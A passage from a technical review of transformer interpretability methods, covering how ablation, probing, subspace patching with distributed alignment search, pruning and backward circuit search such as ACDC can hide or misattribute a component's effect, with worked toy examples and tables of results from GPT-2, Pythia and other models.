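This number is positive whenever $s$ gets more than an equal share of the attention. Because it is linear, it can be split exactly among directions and writers. The subspaces were again small, and removing the signals in them changed the models' performance.

Franco and Crovella also found surprising coordination across heads. Some signals control attention sinks, which are tokens that heads attend to when they have no useful information to move. If many heads read the same control signal, ablating one of them removes little of the effect of the components that write it.

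The 2025 method still overcounted writers. It chose directions and components separately, and its linear substitute for softmax admitted some that made no difference to the attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead treat each combination of one writer and one direction as a candidate. They rank the candidates by integrated gradients of the actual attention weight and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. Most of the resulting signals use a single direction. The traces are also much smaller:

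| Indirect object task | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, 2026 method | Components, 2026 method | Connections per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 85 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 354 | 147 | 76 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 87 | 2.5 |

The last column divides the second count of connections by the number of components, with a component at two token positions counted twice. Every connection has one writer and one reader, so this ratio is also the average number of recorded connections out of each component, which is about two. It probably underestimates how many readers a writer has. The traces include only connections that affect attention through queries and keys on the way to the answer, and the procedure leaves out weaker signals because it stops once it has removed enough to break the attention.

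Privacy can also vary with the input. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues obtained different traces depending on which name came first in the prompt. When they gave the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals those heads received were often specific to the language. An ablation that hides a writer on one type of prompt may therefore leave it visible on another.

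### A census of head pairs

Wang computed the coupling coefficient for every pair of a writer and a later reader in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70–89% of the head pairs in each model were more than two standard deviations from chance orientation. Many of these pairs, which Wang calls avoidant, overlap less than chance would predict, so 70–89% is not the proportion of pairs that share a channel.

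| Head pairs above / below chance | Through keys | Through queries | Through values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Training produces both alignment and avoidance. In freshly initialised models, only 2–3% of pairs are more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. In the two Pythia models that Wang tracked, strong alignment appeared within the first thousand steps. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing until the end of training.

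Avoidance makes channels more private, since a head reads less of the signals meant for other heads. But the overlap stays well above the zero that the vanishing condition requires. Wang calculated the null distribution for one pair of heads in GPT-2 small. For that pair, exactly perpendicular subspaces would score 36 standard deviations below chance. The median avoidant pair in the model scores only 7 to 10 standard deviations below. On the first pair's scale, a score of −8 would still leave 28/36, or about 78%, of the chance-level $C^2$. The scale differs between pairs, so this is only a rough guide.

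In GPT-2 small, nearly half of all head pairs are significantly above chance, so Wang counts a pair as linked only if it stands out from other pairs of the same type at the same distance in layers. This leaves 1,051 links out of 28,512 candidates, or about seven outgoing links per head, counting queries, keys and values separately. Heads in the first two layers tend to send to many later heads, while heads in the middle and late layers mostly receive. Ablating one reader should therefore hide less of an early head than of a later one with fewer readers.

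Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence of similar separation among heads in the same layer of the model they decomposed. The heads tended to read from distinct subspaces and to write to slightly less distinct ones. The heads that attend to the previous token showed limited redundancy in what they read and mostly wrote to different subspaces. Separate reading subspaces make private channels more likely, but the measured differences were too small to suggest that other heads cannot read a given head's input.

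A neuron reads only one direction, or two if it is gated, so neurons might be the best place to look for private channels. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of a neuron and a later neuron, and most overlap at chance level. In 2,066 pairs, however, the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and the highest is 0.89. By chance, one would expect no pair above 0.23. Wang also found that such pairs tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs.

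Even these strongly aligned neurons can have many other, weaker readers. A neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 33,792 neurons in later layers. If their squared cosines with its output average 1/768, the sum is 44, while the best-aligned pair in the model has a squared cosine of 0.79. The weak contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel, so this sum does not show that they carry most of the neuron's effect.

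These figures describe connections the weights make possible. Wang notes that the map does not show which connections carry signals on a given input. Some evidence suggests that its structure matters, however. The map divides GPT-2 small's heads into five communities of strongly linked heads, and one community of 30 contains all five induction heads that Wang had identified from their behaviour. Wang measured induction by giving the model a block of random tokens twice and calculating how much its loss fell on the second copy. Replacing the attention-weighted values of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of that reduction, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

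### Subspaces that many components share

Much of a model can use a channel with very few dimensions. To find directions that as many heads as possible read or write strongly, Wang summed each direction's squared coupling with all the heads' matrices, the embeddings and the final output matrix. From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang chose the two most specific to token position and removed them from the stream before every layer and before the output matrix. This eliminated 82–96% of induction in six models, while removing two random directions eliminated at most 3%. In Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, removing the two chosen directions eliminated 89.5%.

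The same deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. With each added nat, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7, so even the smallest of these increases is severe. The two directions are therefore not a dedicated induction channel. The search picked out the busiest directions in the stream, which probably have many readers, so ablating one reader would leave most of the writers' effect intact. Removing the directions everywhere has a much larger effect because it cuts off every reader at once.

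GPT-2 small also has a more specialised position signal. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found five heads in the model's second and third layers (1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7) whose output for a given type of token varies almost entirely with position. The position embedding already adds this information to the residual stream, but these heads write it again, mostly in new directions. Depending on the head, 0.2% to 18.8% of its position signal lies in the subspace that the embedding uses.

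Each head's position signal lies roughly in a plane. Adler and colleagues compared pairs of these planes by their average squared cosine, which is 1 for identical planes and about 0.004 for random ones. The values ranged from 0.02 for heads 1.8 and 2.7 to 0.61 for heads 1.2 and 1.10. They call the result "a partially redundant bus". In electronics, a bus is a set of lines that several devices share.

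They then took a 20-dimensional subspace containing 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined position signal and removed it from those heads' outputs:

| What they removed | Increase in loss, nats |
|---|---|
| The 20-dimensional subspace, from the position-writing heads | 0.0117 |
| The same subspace, from layer-1 heads that do not write position there | 0.0003 |
| A random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

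The total increase in loss was small, but more than ten times that for a random subspace. It was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028 nats, and absent for tokens that continue a word. The original position embedding was still in the stream, so the increase must have come from components that use the new signal. Attention patterns changed most in layer-2 heads, and the change faded in deeper layers. Fewer components read this channel than read Wang's two directions, but they still include a group of heads. Hiding the five writers by ablation would require removing most of that group.

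### How much of a writer's effect to expect to lose

Oskin built a circuit that provides one of the few direct measurements of how much of a writer's effect passes through a single reader. In the model that Oskin trained, the stream uses only about a quarter of its width, the same quarter at every depth. A random direction therefore lies mostly in the unused part, where no existing component is tuned to read it. Oskin used such directions to connect pairs of newly installed components. Some methods for removing knowledge reserve subspaces during training for a similar reason. When Oskin instead aimed an installed component at a neuron the model had learned during training, two layers later, 86% of the component's effect on the output passed through that neuron. Ablating the neuron would leave the installed component with roughly 14% of its effect, even though the channel was designed to reach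 that neuron.

Naturally trained writers should usually keep more of their effect than that. Several name movers read from the inhibition heads, a group of readers in the next layer reads from the position-writing heads, and many later components read from the first layers of GPT-2 small. To hide a large part of such a writer's effect, a researcher has to remove several readers together, for example by ablating every name mover or everything outside a proposed circuit. Ablating a single reader should hide only part of the effect, more for a middle- or late-layer head with one main reader on the task and less for an early head with many readers.

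An ablation should reduce a writer's effect to exactly zero only in artificial models such as Tracr's, or where it cuts every path from the writer to the output. The final output matrix and thousands of neurons with small random overlaps remain as readers after almost any ablation, and avoidant heads still overlap with the writers they avoid. None of the trained channels measured so far meets the vanishing condition exactly. These studies measured alignment, dimensions or the importance of writers to a reader, but none reports the share of a writer's effect that an ablation hides across a representative sample of components. It is therefore still unknown how often a single ablation hides, say, 90% of a writer's effect in a current large model.

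## Information that is present in the stream but not read

After a component is ablated, the residual stream still contains what the components that feed it added. In the two-coordinate example, suppose A adds (3, 0) on some inputs and nothing on others. Once B is ablated, the logit is 1 on both kinds of input, but the first coordinate is still 3 on the first kind and 0 on the second. The two kinds of input are therefore still distinguishable in the stream, although the output no longer depends on the difference.

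### What a probe measures

Researchers often inspect the stream with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. In the example, a probe that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 1.5 classifies every input correctly, with or without B. The probe is in effect an extra reader, so its accuracy depends on what the writers write, not on what the model's own readers respond to.

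*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks on probes. The first trains the probe on random labels, one for each word, to measure how much of its accuracy could come from memorising words. This check would not detect B's absence, since A's signal is real. The second, by Elazar and colleagues, removes the direction the probe uses and measures how much the model's performance changes. Like any ablation, it measures use only in the model it is run on, so in the example it would detect the first coordinate's importance only when B is in place.

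Intact models can also contain decodable information that they use little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split it into many learned features. It ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes recovered hierarchical relations between concepts from all four models tested, but the directions they found in Qwen3 14B often influenced the predicted word only weakly.

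Information can go unused even when it lies in a direction that later components read. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer's residual stream, using only trials on which the model had answered wrongly. The probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. If that model's output matrix responds to nearly every direction, as GPT-2's does, it probably read the correct answer too, and a stronger signal for another answer outweighed it.

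High probe accuracy is good evidence that some component writes the information, but it doesn't show which component does so or that the model uses the information. In GPT-2 small, for example, a probe for token position could rely on the position embedding or on the attention heads that write position again.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) defines two ways a direction can have no effect on a task. A direction is causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never changes the output. It is dormant if substituting values from other inputs of the task leaves the output roughly unchanged, but some other value would change the output substantially.

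MLP layers contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to the residual stream through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with only 768 rows, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity to zero. Many more components read from the residual stream. In the stream after layer 8, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that every later component sends to zero, or even one that all the later heads' query matrices send to zero.

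Ablation can create both disconnected and dormant directions. Removing B from the example disconnects the first coordinate, because A still varies it but nothing reads it. Removing A instead makes that coordinate dormant, because it is now always 0, though B would still double a nonzero value. The vanishing condition holds when everything a writer can add lies in directions that are disconnected in the ablated model.

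Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a similar set, the behavioural null-space:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the rest of the model and $X$ is a set of states. Ablating a reader changes $\psi$, which usually enlarges the null-space because fewer input matrices have to map $v$ to zero, but can also shrink it. If B added twice the first coordinate to the logit and another reader subtracted the same amount, the first coordinate would have no effect in the intact model, but ablating either reader would give it one.

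### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a disconnected or a dormant direction by itself does nothing, but patching along their sum can change the output. To patch a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher replaces only the part of the state $h$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of a state $h'$ from another input:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + (v^{\top}h' - v^{\top}h)\,v.$$

The bracket determines how far the state moves, and $v$ determines the direction. If $v$ mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one, the disconnected part makes the bracket large and the dormant part makes the movement change the output.

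Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number. It receives $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their components along $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives (2, 2, 0), which we add to (1, 0, 1) to get the patched state (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

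| Patch | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along $v$ gives the same output as patching $h_3$, the unit that carries the number. But patching along $v$ leaves $h_3$ at its old value, 1. The remaining 4 in the output comes through $h_2$, which is zero on every real input. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along $v$.

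The same thing happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the output as intended. They searched the neurons of the layer-8 MLP for the signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. This MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage fall in the correct name's logit margin, so a fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

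| Patch | Fall in margin | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction learned in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ sends to zero | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction learned in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

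Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the margin, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half. Most of that effect depended on a component of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The remaining 13.5% suggests that the other component was only approximately dormant. The direction learned in the stream, by contrast, lost little of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the name movers' queries do not read.

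Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP between a writer and a reader that share a channel. The MLP's neurons respond to the signal in the stream, and some of that response falls in the dimensions that $W_{\text{out}}$ discards. $W_{\text{out}}$ can also write to every direction in the stream, including the channel. Both can be true even if the MLP plays no part in the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

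### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the correct direction in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), would also fail the test, which discards the unread part of a direction and patches the rest. The unread part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), produces only 20% of the intended change, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

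That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line that the vector spans, so the vector must be rescaled to length one. The output is then 5, and (0, 0, 1) passes. But the illusory direction also passes, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction and the readable part of every candidate lies along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. The objection therefore still applies to the toy network, where the test cannot distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. It is weaker for GPT-2's MLP, where the readable part has up to 768 dimensions.

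Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the correct one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with the outputs of attention heads. Their interpretation therefore assumes that heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation. They also consider whether the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal and cancel each other, like the +4 and −4 in the toy network. They think this is less likely, partly because random weights produce the same result.

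Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 solves the task more than 90% of the time. They add that a logit margin can fall by half without changing the prediction, for example when the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But a low flip rate is weak evidence against a single component. In their own results, a direction learned in inhibition head 8.6 flipped no predictions, and one learned in 8.6 and 8.10 together flipped fewer than 20%, although both heads belong to the circuit. Patching the whole MLP layer did not reduce the margin, which is better evidence against the MLP.

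The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts GPT-2 XL recalled. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than produce the answer it was trained for. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the model recalls facts, though it fits their warning that a successful patch can be uninformative.

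Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The model still does not use latent structure on the inputs studied, so both views imply the same caution when asking what a writer does in the intact model.

### How the training objective inflates the effect

The direction learned in the stream also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

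$$e(d) = (w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta),$$

and patching the whole state has the effect $w^{\top}\Delta$. The effects along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to that of the whole. In the toy network, the three directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ contribute 4, −4 and 4, which sum to 4. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

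The largest possible effect of a single direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w^{\top}\Delta + \|w\|\|\Delta\|)$. In the toy network this is about 8.3, more than twice the effect of patching the whole state. The training objective determines where the learned direction's effect falls within the range the network allows. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, so a larger effect keeps lowering the loss until the model is almost certain of the target answer.

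Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models and 90 tasks. They first patched the last state before the final output matrix, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect, $T$, as replacing the input. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to squared error with $T$ as the target, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. Inside six smaller models, cross-entropy directions exceeded the effect of whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Directions trained to match each location's own whole-state effect came close to it, so most of the excess came from the objective.

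At 4,300 locations, patching the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state, alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. The median effect of the learned direction was small, at $0.04\,T$. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 75% of the total effect, so the learned patches worked mainly by changing where later heads attended. A larger effect from the direction than from the whole state does not by itself prove that the direction is illusory, because the comparison measures effect size and not whether the direction represents the intended feature.

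### Patches that seem to revive a hidden writer

This illusion can arise when a component's output stays in the stream but the components that read it have been removed. In the model without B, the first coordinate is disconnected because nothing reads it. The second is dormant because it is always 1, although the output matrix reads it. Suppose we patch the state (3, 1), from an input on which A writes, into the state (0, 1), from an input on which A writes nothing. Replacing the whole state leaves the logit at 1. Patching only along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds (1.5, 1.5) to the state, which raises the logit to 2.5.

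A's signal seems to affect the output again, but B is still missing. The patch copied half of the difference in the first coordinate into the second, a connection the model does not have. Patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ would instead lower the logit to −0.5. The researcher's choice of direction determines whether A appears to raise or lower the logit, so neither result shows what A did in the intact model. Restoring B differs because the intact model does contain the path through B.

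The formula for the largest effect explains why a learned direction can succeed here. When no remaining reader responds to a writer's change, $w^{\top}\Delta = 0$, but the best direction still has an effect of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|\|\Delta\|$, which is 1.5 in this example. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a similar case in a real model. Its activations encode the moral framing of a question in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that determines the model's judgments. A probe can decode the framing, but the framing has no measurable effect on those judgments.

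Grant and colleagues call an intervention's departure from the model's natural states harmless if it lies in the behavioural null-space and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. To test how easily a search finds such pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit was inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed its input beyond the usual range. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search (DAS) trained on these models often favoured the planted pathways. When the pathways used new units or drove existing neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the successful patches. On subject–verb agreement, DAS mostly did not use them in GPT-2 small but used them more often in the larger models.

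Checking whether a patched state looks ordinary did not reliably expose the problem. On the pronoun task, successful patches that depended on the planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural states than other successful patches. Liu and Chen instead forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on abnormal neuron activity by this measure. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where about 30% of DAS's successes depended on such activity when they barred it from its usual direction and from one or four of the main directions of variation.

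The low rate for standard patches suggests only that they rarely open pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range. The same measure detected 80–94% of successes through planted pathways of this kind, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of neuron values was unusual. It is unknown how often standard patches open pathways of the second kind.

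## How pruning and circuit search discard writers

Pruning deletes weights from a neural network to make it smaller or reduce the compute it needs. Circuit search deletes connections to find out which ones a behaviour needs. Both remove many parts one after another, so both can delete everything that takes input from a component before they evaluate that component. Researchers first counted this effect in pruning, where they could identify every weight that no longer had a path to the output.

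### Surviving weights that do nothing

In a layered network without a residual stream, a neuron affects the output only through its outgoing weights to the next layer. If pruning deletes all of these, the neuron's incoming weights remain but no longer affect the output. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, call such weights implicitly pruned. They worked mainly with LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In each round they trained it, removed 20% of the remaining connections or units in each layer, and reset the surviving weights to their initial values. An implicitly pruned weight gets no gradient, so training leaves it at its initial value. Methods that remove whole units implicitly prune many weights, and they looked more competitive once Paganini and Forde counted those weights as removed.

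With further training, later components could still learn to read what a writer adds to a residual stream. A neuron in a plain network has a fixed set of outgoing connections, so once pruning deletes them, further training cannot restore the neuron's effect on the output.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite et al., 2020) gives a simple test for disconnected weights. The test sets every surviving weight to 1 and every pruned weight to 0, feeds in an input of all ones, and computes the gradient of the summed logits with respect to each weight. No weight is negative, so contributions along different paths cannot cancel. In a plain network, the gradient of a surviving weight is the number of surviving paths from input to output that pass through it, so a gradient of 0 means that the weight is disconnected. For example, if a neuron has four incoming weights from input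 units and two outgoing weights to output units, each incoming weight has a gradient of 2 and each outgoing weight has a gradient of 4. If we prune both outgoing weights, the gradients of the four incoming weights fall to 0.

In a control experiment on methods that prune before training, Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling the pruned positions within each layer did not hurt accuracy. They used the test to check whether shuffling had reconnected stranded weights and so made the network larger. The shuffled networks had at most 0.26% more connected weights at the highest sparsities where pruning after training still preserved full accuracy, and at most 3.5% more at the highest sparsities tested. Disconnected weights were rare in these networks, most of which kept at least several per cent of their weights.

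Heavier pruning cuts off far more of the connections it leaves in place. In *Connectivity Matters*, Vysogorets and Kempe (2021) call a connection inactive if the network's output does not depend on its value for any input. Effective sparsity is the share of connections that are inactive, whether pruning deleted them or only cut them off. In their illustration, pruning deletes 11 of 21 connections and cuts off 5 of the remaining 10, so the usual sparsity is 11/21 but the effective sparsity is 16/21.

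Deleting 99% of a digit classifier's weights at random left only about 0.1% of the original weights active, so roughly nine in ten of the surviving weights did nothing. With LAMP, which removes small weights using a cut-off adapted to each layer, at least nine in ten surviving weights were eventually inactive on every architecture tested. The gap between surviving and active weights is often negligible in networks that keep 1–10% of their weights, but it was large in the digit classifier, which kept 1%. The gap tends to be smaller in convolutional networks because several weights connect each pair of channels.

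These counts come from image classifiers and do not carry over directly to language models. In a transformer, the residual stream carries each neuron's output directly to the final output matrix. When individual weights are pruned, a neuron's incoming weights therefore usually lose their effect on the output only if all of its outgoing weights are deleted, and each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 of those. Circuit search can disconnect a writer much more easily because it deletes whole components or connections.

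### Scoring again after each round

Some pruning methods leave almost no inactive weights. One of them, SynFlow, prunes in 100 rounds and rescores the remaining weights each time. A weight's score is the total strength of the paths through it, where a path's strength is the product of the magnitudes of its weights. A stranded weight lies on no complete path, so it scores zero and is removed in the next round. Vysogorets and Kempe found the same behaviour in an iterative version of SNIP, which scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. This is the right result for compression, since deleting a stranded weight doesn't hurt performance.

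Pruning by the new scores can also remove weights that are still connected. Frankle and colleagues describe a feedback loop in SynFlow that they call neuron collapse. When a neuron loses one outgoing weight, all its incoming weights lie on fewer paths, so their scores fall. They are then more likely to be pruned in the next round, and pruning them lowers the scores of the remaining outgoing weights. If a neuron has ten equally strong outgoing routes and loses three, the score of every incoming weight falls by 30%, although the weights themselves have not changed.

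SynFlow removed 29–69% of the neurons in four networks, while SNIP removed 5–32% at the same sparsities and magnitude pruning removed less than 1%. Shuffling the pruned positions within each layer restored most of the neurons SynFlow had removed. In two of the networks, shuffling also raised accuracy at extreme sparsities, which suggests that some of the lost neurons had been useful.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used pruning to explain a network instead of compressing it. They looked for the smallest set of convolution kernels (the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another) that would reproduce a single feature of an image classifier. For one feature in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 kernels that lead to it were enough to closely match its responses. Many of their circuits contained dead ends, which are kernels with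 no path forward to the feature or none back to the image. There was no complete path from the image to the feature in 5.7% of the circuits that kept 1% of the kernels, 29.8% of those that kept 0.5%, and 80.7% of those that kept 0.1%.

Hamblin and colleagues also point out that removing a parameter can have a very different effect in the intact network than in one where other parameters have already been pruned. They tested FORCE, a method meant to measure importance in the final sparse network. Because the scores are themselves used to select that network, FORCE prunes a little, scores again and repeats. In their experiments it preserved features about as well as methods that scored every kernel once in the intact network. The choice of network for scoring therefore made little difference to how well the circuits performed, though it can greatly change which components a circuit contains.

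### Searching backwards from the output

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that automates the backward tracing Wang and colleagues did by hand for the indirect object task. The user supplies prompts that elicit a behaviour, matching corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores what every component writes, then works through the components from the output to the input.

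At each component $v$, it takes the earlier components that feed $v$ one at a time. For each such component $w$, it ablates only the connection from $w$ to $v$, using the stored corrupted value. It removes the connection permanently if

$$D(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

Here $G$ is the intact model, $H$ is the model with all earlier removals in place, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the connection under test. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from the intact model's. ACDC puts the connection back if the divergence rises by $\tau$ or more, and it does not revisit any decision.

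ACDC decides which of a component's outgoing connections to keep before it tests the incoming ones. If it removes all the outgoing connections, nothing the component receives can reach the output through it, so every incoming connection has a measured effect of exactly zero. This can happen even in a trained model, because ACDC can also remove a component's direct connection to the final output matrix.

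ACDC has a setting for the order in which it tries the connections into a single component. By default, it tries connections from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. The researchers found one case in which changing this order changed the result.

ACDC's best result is on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that the search added few spurious connections on that task, but weaker evidence about what it left out.

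On the indirect object task, ACDC failed to recover the heads that lower the correct name's score when it used the logit margin as its measure. Removing such a head raises the margin, so the measured drop is negative and falls below any positive threshold for keeping the head. With KL divergence, which counts any change in the predictions, the search recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. A search that discards these heads would also discard any earlier component that affects the output only through them.

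### One writer with ten readers

Suppose component A feeds ten parallel readers, B1 to B10. Each reader adds 0.4 to the margin for the correct answer when it receives A's signal, and nothing when it receives the corrupted value. The margin is 4, and ablating A in the intact model lowers it to 0. We search backwards and remove every connection whose removal lowers the margin by less than 0.5.

| Connection tested | Margin before | Margin after | Cost | Decision |
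|---|---|---|---|---|
| B10 to output | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Remove |
| B9 to output | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | Remove |
| B8 to B2, in turn | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 each | Remove all |
| B1 to output | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Remove |
| A to output | 0 | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| A to each reader | 0 | 0 | 0 | Remove all |

A's effect in the intact model is eight times the threshold, yet the measured effect of each of its connections is zero. The search returns an empty circuit for a behaviour that the model performs well because the threshold limits the effect of each removal but not the total. Together, $n$ removals can have an effect of almost $n\tau$, so in a graph of 32,000 connections, even a tiny threshold allows a large total effect.

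KL divergence makes this failure less likely, because it grows faster than the margin shrinks. If the model is choosing between two tokens, a margin of 4 gives the correct one a probability of 98.2%. Removing the first reader raises the divergence by only 0.0016. The sixth removal adds 0.050, the seventh would add 0.072, and the tenth 0.173. With a threshold of 0.06, the search removes six readers and keeps the other four, along with A's connections to them. With a threshold of 0.2, it removes all ten readers and A. Whether the search finds A therefore depends on the measure and the threshold as well as the model.

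The search is more likely to discard A when A has many weak readers than when its readers are redundant. If any one of the ten readers could supply the whole margin of 4, removing the first nine would leave the margin unchanged and removing the last would reduce it by 4, so the search would keep that last reader and its connection to A. The resulting circuit would include A, though it would lack the other nine readers.

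Dropping a writer is correct when its readers have no part in the behaviour. If B1 to B10 contributed nothing here, A would have no effect through them even in the intact model. Dropping a writer is also harmless when the goal is only a smaller model. The mistake in the example is treating ten small effects as zero. Removing all ten readers in a single test would have had an effect of 4, well over the threshold.

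### Searching forwards

A search that removes whole components under the same threshold but starts at the input has a different problem. It tests A first, measures an effect of 4 and keeps A. It then removes the ten readers one at a time, which leaves A with no readers. In the mirror image of this model, ten writers each supply 0.4 through a single reader, B.

| Model | Backwards from the output | Forwards from the input |
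|---|---|---|
| One writer A, ten readers | Drops the readers, then A | Keeps A, drops the readers |
| Ten writers, one reader B | Keeps B, drops the writers | Drops the writers, then B |

The final margin is zero in all four cases. Once a forward search removes a component's writers, it hides that component's effect, just as a backward search does when it removes a component's readers. If the forward search removed connections instead of components, it would lose A too, because removing any one of A's ten outgoing connections lowers the margin by only 0.4.

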